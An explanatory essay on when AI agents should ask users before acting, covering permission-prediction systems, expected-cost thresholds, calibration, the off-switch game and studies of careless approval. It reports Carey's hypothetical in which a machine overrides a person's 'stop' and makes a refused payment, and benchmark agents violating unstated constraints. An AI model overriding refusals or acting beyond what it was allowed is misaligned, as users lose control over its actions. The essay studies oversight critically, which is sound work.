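ARIEL, the system that Flemings and colleagues built, acts only when an earlier answer seems to settle the new request. For example, someone who let a bank have their full social security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose.

A language model first sorts kinds of data into levels of sensitivity, recipients into levels of trust, and so on. ARIEL then looks for past requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect. An earlier approval carries over if the new request is no riskier, and an earlier refusal carries over if the new request is at least as risky. Similarly, a precedent without a recorded reason binds only cases that are at least as strong.

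People contradict themselves, so a user's earlier answers can conflict. When they do, ARIEL takes a majority vote. It passes the request to the user if the vote is tied or if no earlier answer settles it.

A majority vote seems too weak a basis for acting without asking the user. With five relevant approvals and four refusals, ARIEL shares the data just as it would with nine approvals. The vote also counts old answers as much as recent ones, so if a user has lately become more cautious, her earlier approvals can outweigh her recent refusals. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that ARIEL can't detect changing preferences, and mention that developers could make it consult the user whenever past answers conflict. That would be the better default for anything sensitive.

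ARIEL was tested on answers from two existing surveys, one about smart speakers and one about student records. Of 20 errors examined from the smart-speaker survey, five came from contradictory answers. One person refused to share their bank details with finance apps for making transactions, but approved the same request when no purpose was given. The person may have misread a question or had a reason that the survey didn't record. The other 15 errors came from the language model, which put data or recipients in the wrong order or at the wrong level.

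### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the person wants this action now. If the system acts without asking, it does the wrong thing with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong action. If it asks, it pays the cost of a question. Assuming that the person answers correctly, the system should act without asking only if

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of a question

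which is the same as

p > 1 − (cost of a question / cost of a wrong action)

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as asking a question, p must exceed 0.95 for the system to act without asking. The table gives the threshold for other ratios, with rough examples.

| Example of a wrong action | Cost, if a question costs 1 | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the wrong background music | 2 | 50% |
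| Ordering lunch from the wrong caterer | 5 | 80% |
| Giving an unwanted discount | 20 | 95% |
| Sending a private message to the wrong person | 100 | 99% |
| Deleting the only copy of the accounts | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as a question, an accuracy of 85.1 per cent isn't enough to justify acting without asking, because the expected harm is 0.149 × 20, or about that of 3 questions. Even 94.4 per cent falls just short, at 1.12. These figures may overstate the harm a little, because Wu and colleagues' system sometimes erred by refusing to share, which may be less harmful. But when it predicted that a person would share, it was wrong 7.2 per cent of the time, which still gives an expected harm of 1.44.

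The probability also has to be accurate for the individual request. Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests and is 99 per cent reliable on 90 easy ones and 60 per cent reliable on 10 hard ones. Its average is 95.1 per cent, just above the threshold. If it acts on all 100, the expected loss is 18 for the easy requests and 80 for the hard ones. The total of 98 is hardly better than asking about everything. If it acts on the easy requests and asks about the hard ones, the total is 28.

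In the permission study, the system was always right about whether people would share their fitness goals, but right only 59.1 per cent of the time about payment details. Its accuracy also varied between users, averaging 97.6 per cent for the fifth it predicted best and 69.7 per cent for the fifth it predicted worst. For one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and rarely in others, it was right less than half the time.

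A system can apply the rule correctly only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 97 per cent of the cases where it reports 97 per cent. If it is right in only 85 per cent of those cases, it will still act each time, with an expected loss of 3 rather than the 0.6 it calculates. Calibration often gets worse on new kinds of case, where asking is most important. An underconfident system does less damage but asks people unnecessary questions.

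In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files, so that software could apply the user's rules to them. In a simulation where the user had banned a whole category, 14 per cent of the tools in that category still got through. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the model had made most of its mistakes with high confidence. A system that asks only when it is unsure will miss such mistakes, which is another reason to check some high-confidence cases at random.

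### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a closely related result in 2016 with what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the goal from what the person does, including how they answer questions.

In one version, *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person stop it. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the machine doesn't know. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. A person who knows what they want will allow the action only when U is positive, so proposing it is worth

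E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than either alternative.

Suppose a payment has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 5 to the person and a 10 per cent chance of costing them 20. Paying immediately is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 on average. Proposing the payment first is worth 4.5, because the person will stop it if it is bad. The gain from deferring is therefore 2, which is (1 − p) × the loss from a wrong action, where p is the probability that the action is right. The system should ask when this gain exceeds the burden of a question. A machine that is certain about the person's goal gains nothing by deferring, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should make machines uncertain about that goal.

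Ryan Carey objected in 2017 that this incentive can disappear if the machine has the wrong model of the person. Suppose the machine is 97 per cent sure that the person wants the payment. It also assumes that people press "stop" in a fifth of cases where they want an action and in four-fifths of cases where they don't. If the person presses "stop", the machine should, by Bayes' rule, still be 89 per cent sure that they want the payment. Paying is then worth about 2.25 on average, so the machine pays.

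If the machine's model of the person is right, overriding them is in their interest. But if this person never presses "stop" by mistake, the machine has made a payment they refused. Making the machine uncertain about its model too, as defenders might propose, helps only if it seriously considers a model close to the truth, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't identify that model from behaviour alone. It seems safer to make a refusal binding, at least for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, than to let the machine weigh it as evidence.

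### Approving without reading

Both the rule for asking and the basic off-switch game assume that the person answers correctly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they respond when coding agents request permission. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after a while the requests seemed similar, "so after that, I stopped caring".

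People probably overstate their care in surveys like this, so the true figures may be worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite evidence that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined, agents were running with automatic approval. Some users had chosen this because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports the prompts were uninformative, typically because they showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Even someone who reads such a prompt carefully may not be giving informed consent, since they may approve a command to run a short script, for instance, without knowing what the script contains.

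Yan tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

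People who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided on every action and 54 per cent for those with the language model. The difference from the language-model group wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so the rules mostly postponed the decisions. When the agent asked, participants usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually.

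Fatigue from too many prompts doesn't easily explain this, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average) than the group that decided on every action (18). Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show this. Part of the group with rules joined later, without random assignment, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Some approvals also seem sensible. For example, all 31 people with rules who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes.

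Careless approval changes the rule for asking. If a person stops only a share d of the wrong actions put to them, a question prevents only that share of the expected harm, so acting without asking is cheaper whenever

d × (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of a question

The participants with rules refused about a third of the unrequested actions they were asked about. If d is a third and the losses are still 20 and 1, the threshold for p falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so an accuracy of 85.1 per cent is now enough. But the system hasn't become safer. Acting and asking now both have an expected loss of about 3, because the questions have become nearly useless. For serious actions, a company should make its prompts clearer and rarer, or forbid the action, before it considers automating the approvals.

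Careless approvals also make the decision record less reliable. A permission predictor that learns from them will learn that the user approves nearly everything. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests a more cautious approach, in which the system could propose a standing rule after the user has approved several messages to the same recipient, and let the user confirm it. The system then uses its prediction only to prompt a question, and the user gives real consent to a class of actions by confirming the rule.

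### Whether models ask when they should

Many agents let the language model decide when to ask the user a question, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 office-work sessions each. The instructions deliberately left out information, and the models had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work that the answer would change.

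Models also seem bad at recognising when a person's past answers don't settle a new request. On the smart-speaker survey, Flemings and colleagues gave GPT-5 each person's earlier answers and let it reply "undetermined". It gave that reply for 79 of 5,000 requests, while ARIEL, using the same model, left 1,190 undecided. The requests ARIEL left undecided were harder. When GPT-5 had to answer every request, its F1 score for identifying approvals was 60 out of 100 on those and 86 on the rest.

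Most of ARIEL's advantage may come from choosing which requests to pass to the user, rather than from reasoning better about the others. On the student records, for example, it raised GPT-5's F1 score for approvals from 74 to 85. But it answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while GPT-5 alone answered nearly all of them. On the 1,603 that ARIEL answered, GPT-5 scored 82 without ARIEL's logic.

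Newer models have a related problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). When the goal was unclear, agents completed far fewer tasks, partly because some stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

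Some of these agents had broken rules that nobody had told them about, so they weren't disobeying. But an agent that doesn't know what it may touch has a good reason to ask, even if it can finish the job without asking. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the agents had received a full answer to every question they asked, they could have completed much of the unfinished work, but most of the violations would have remained. This suggests that agents tend to ask when they are stuck, and seldom ask when they can carry on but might be doing something the user would forbid.

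How often agents asked for permission depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. A developer can therefore program the harness to ask, for instance by requiring approval before any payment, instead of relying on the model to detect that it lacks permission.
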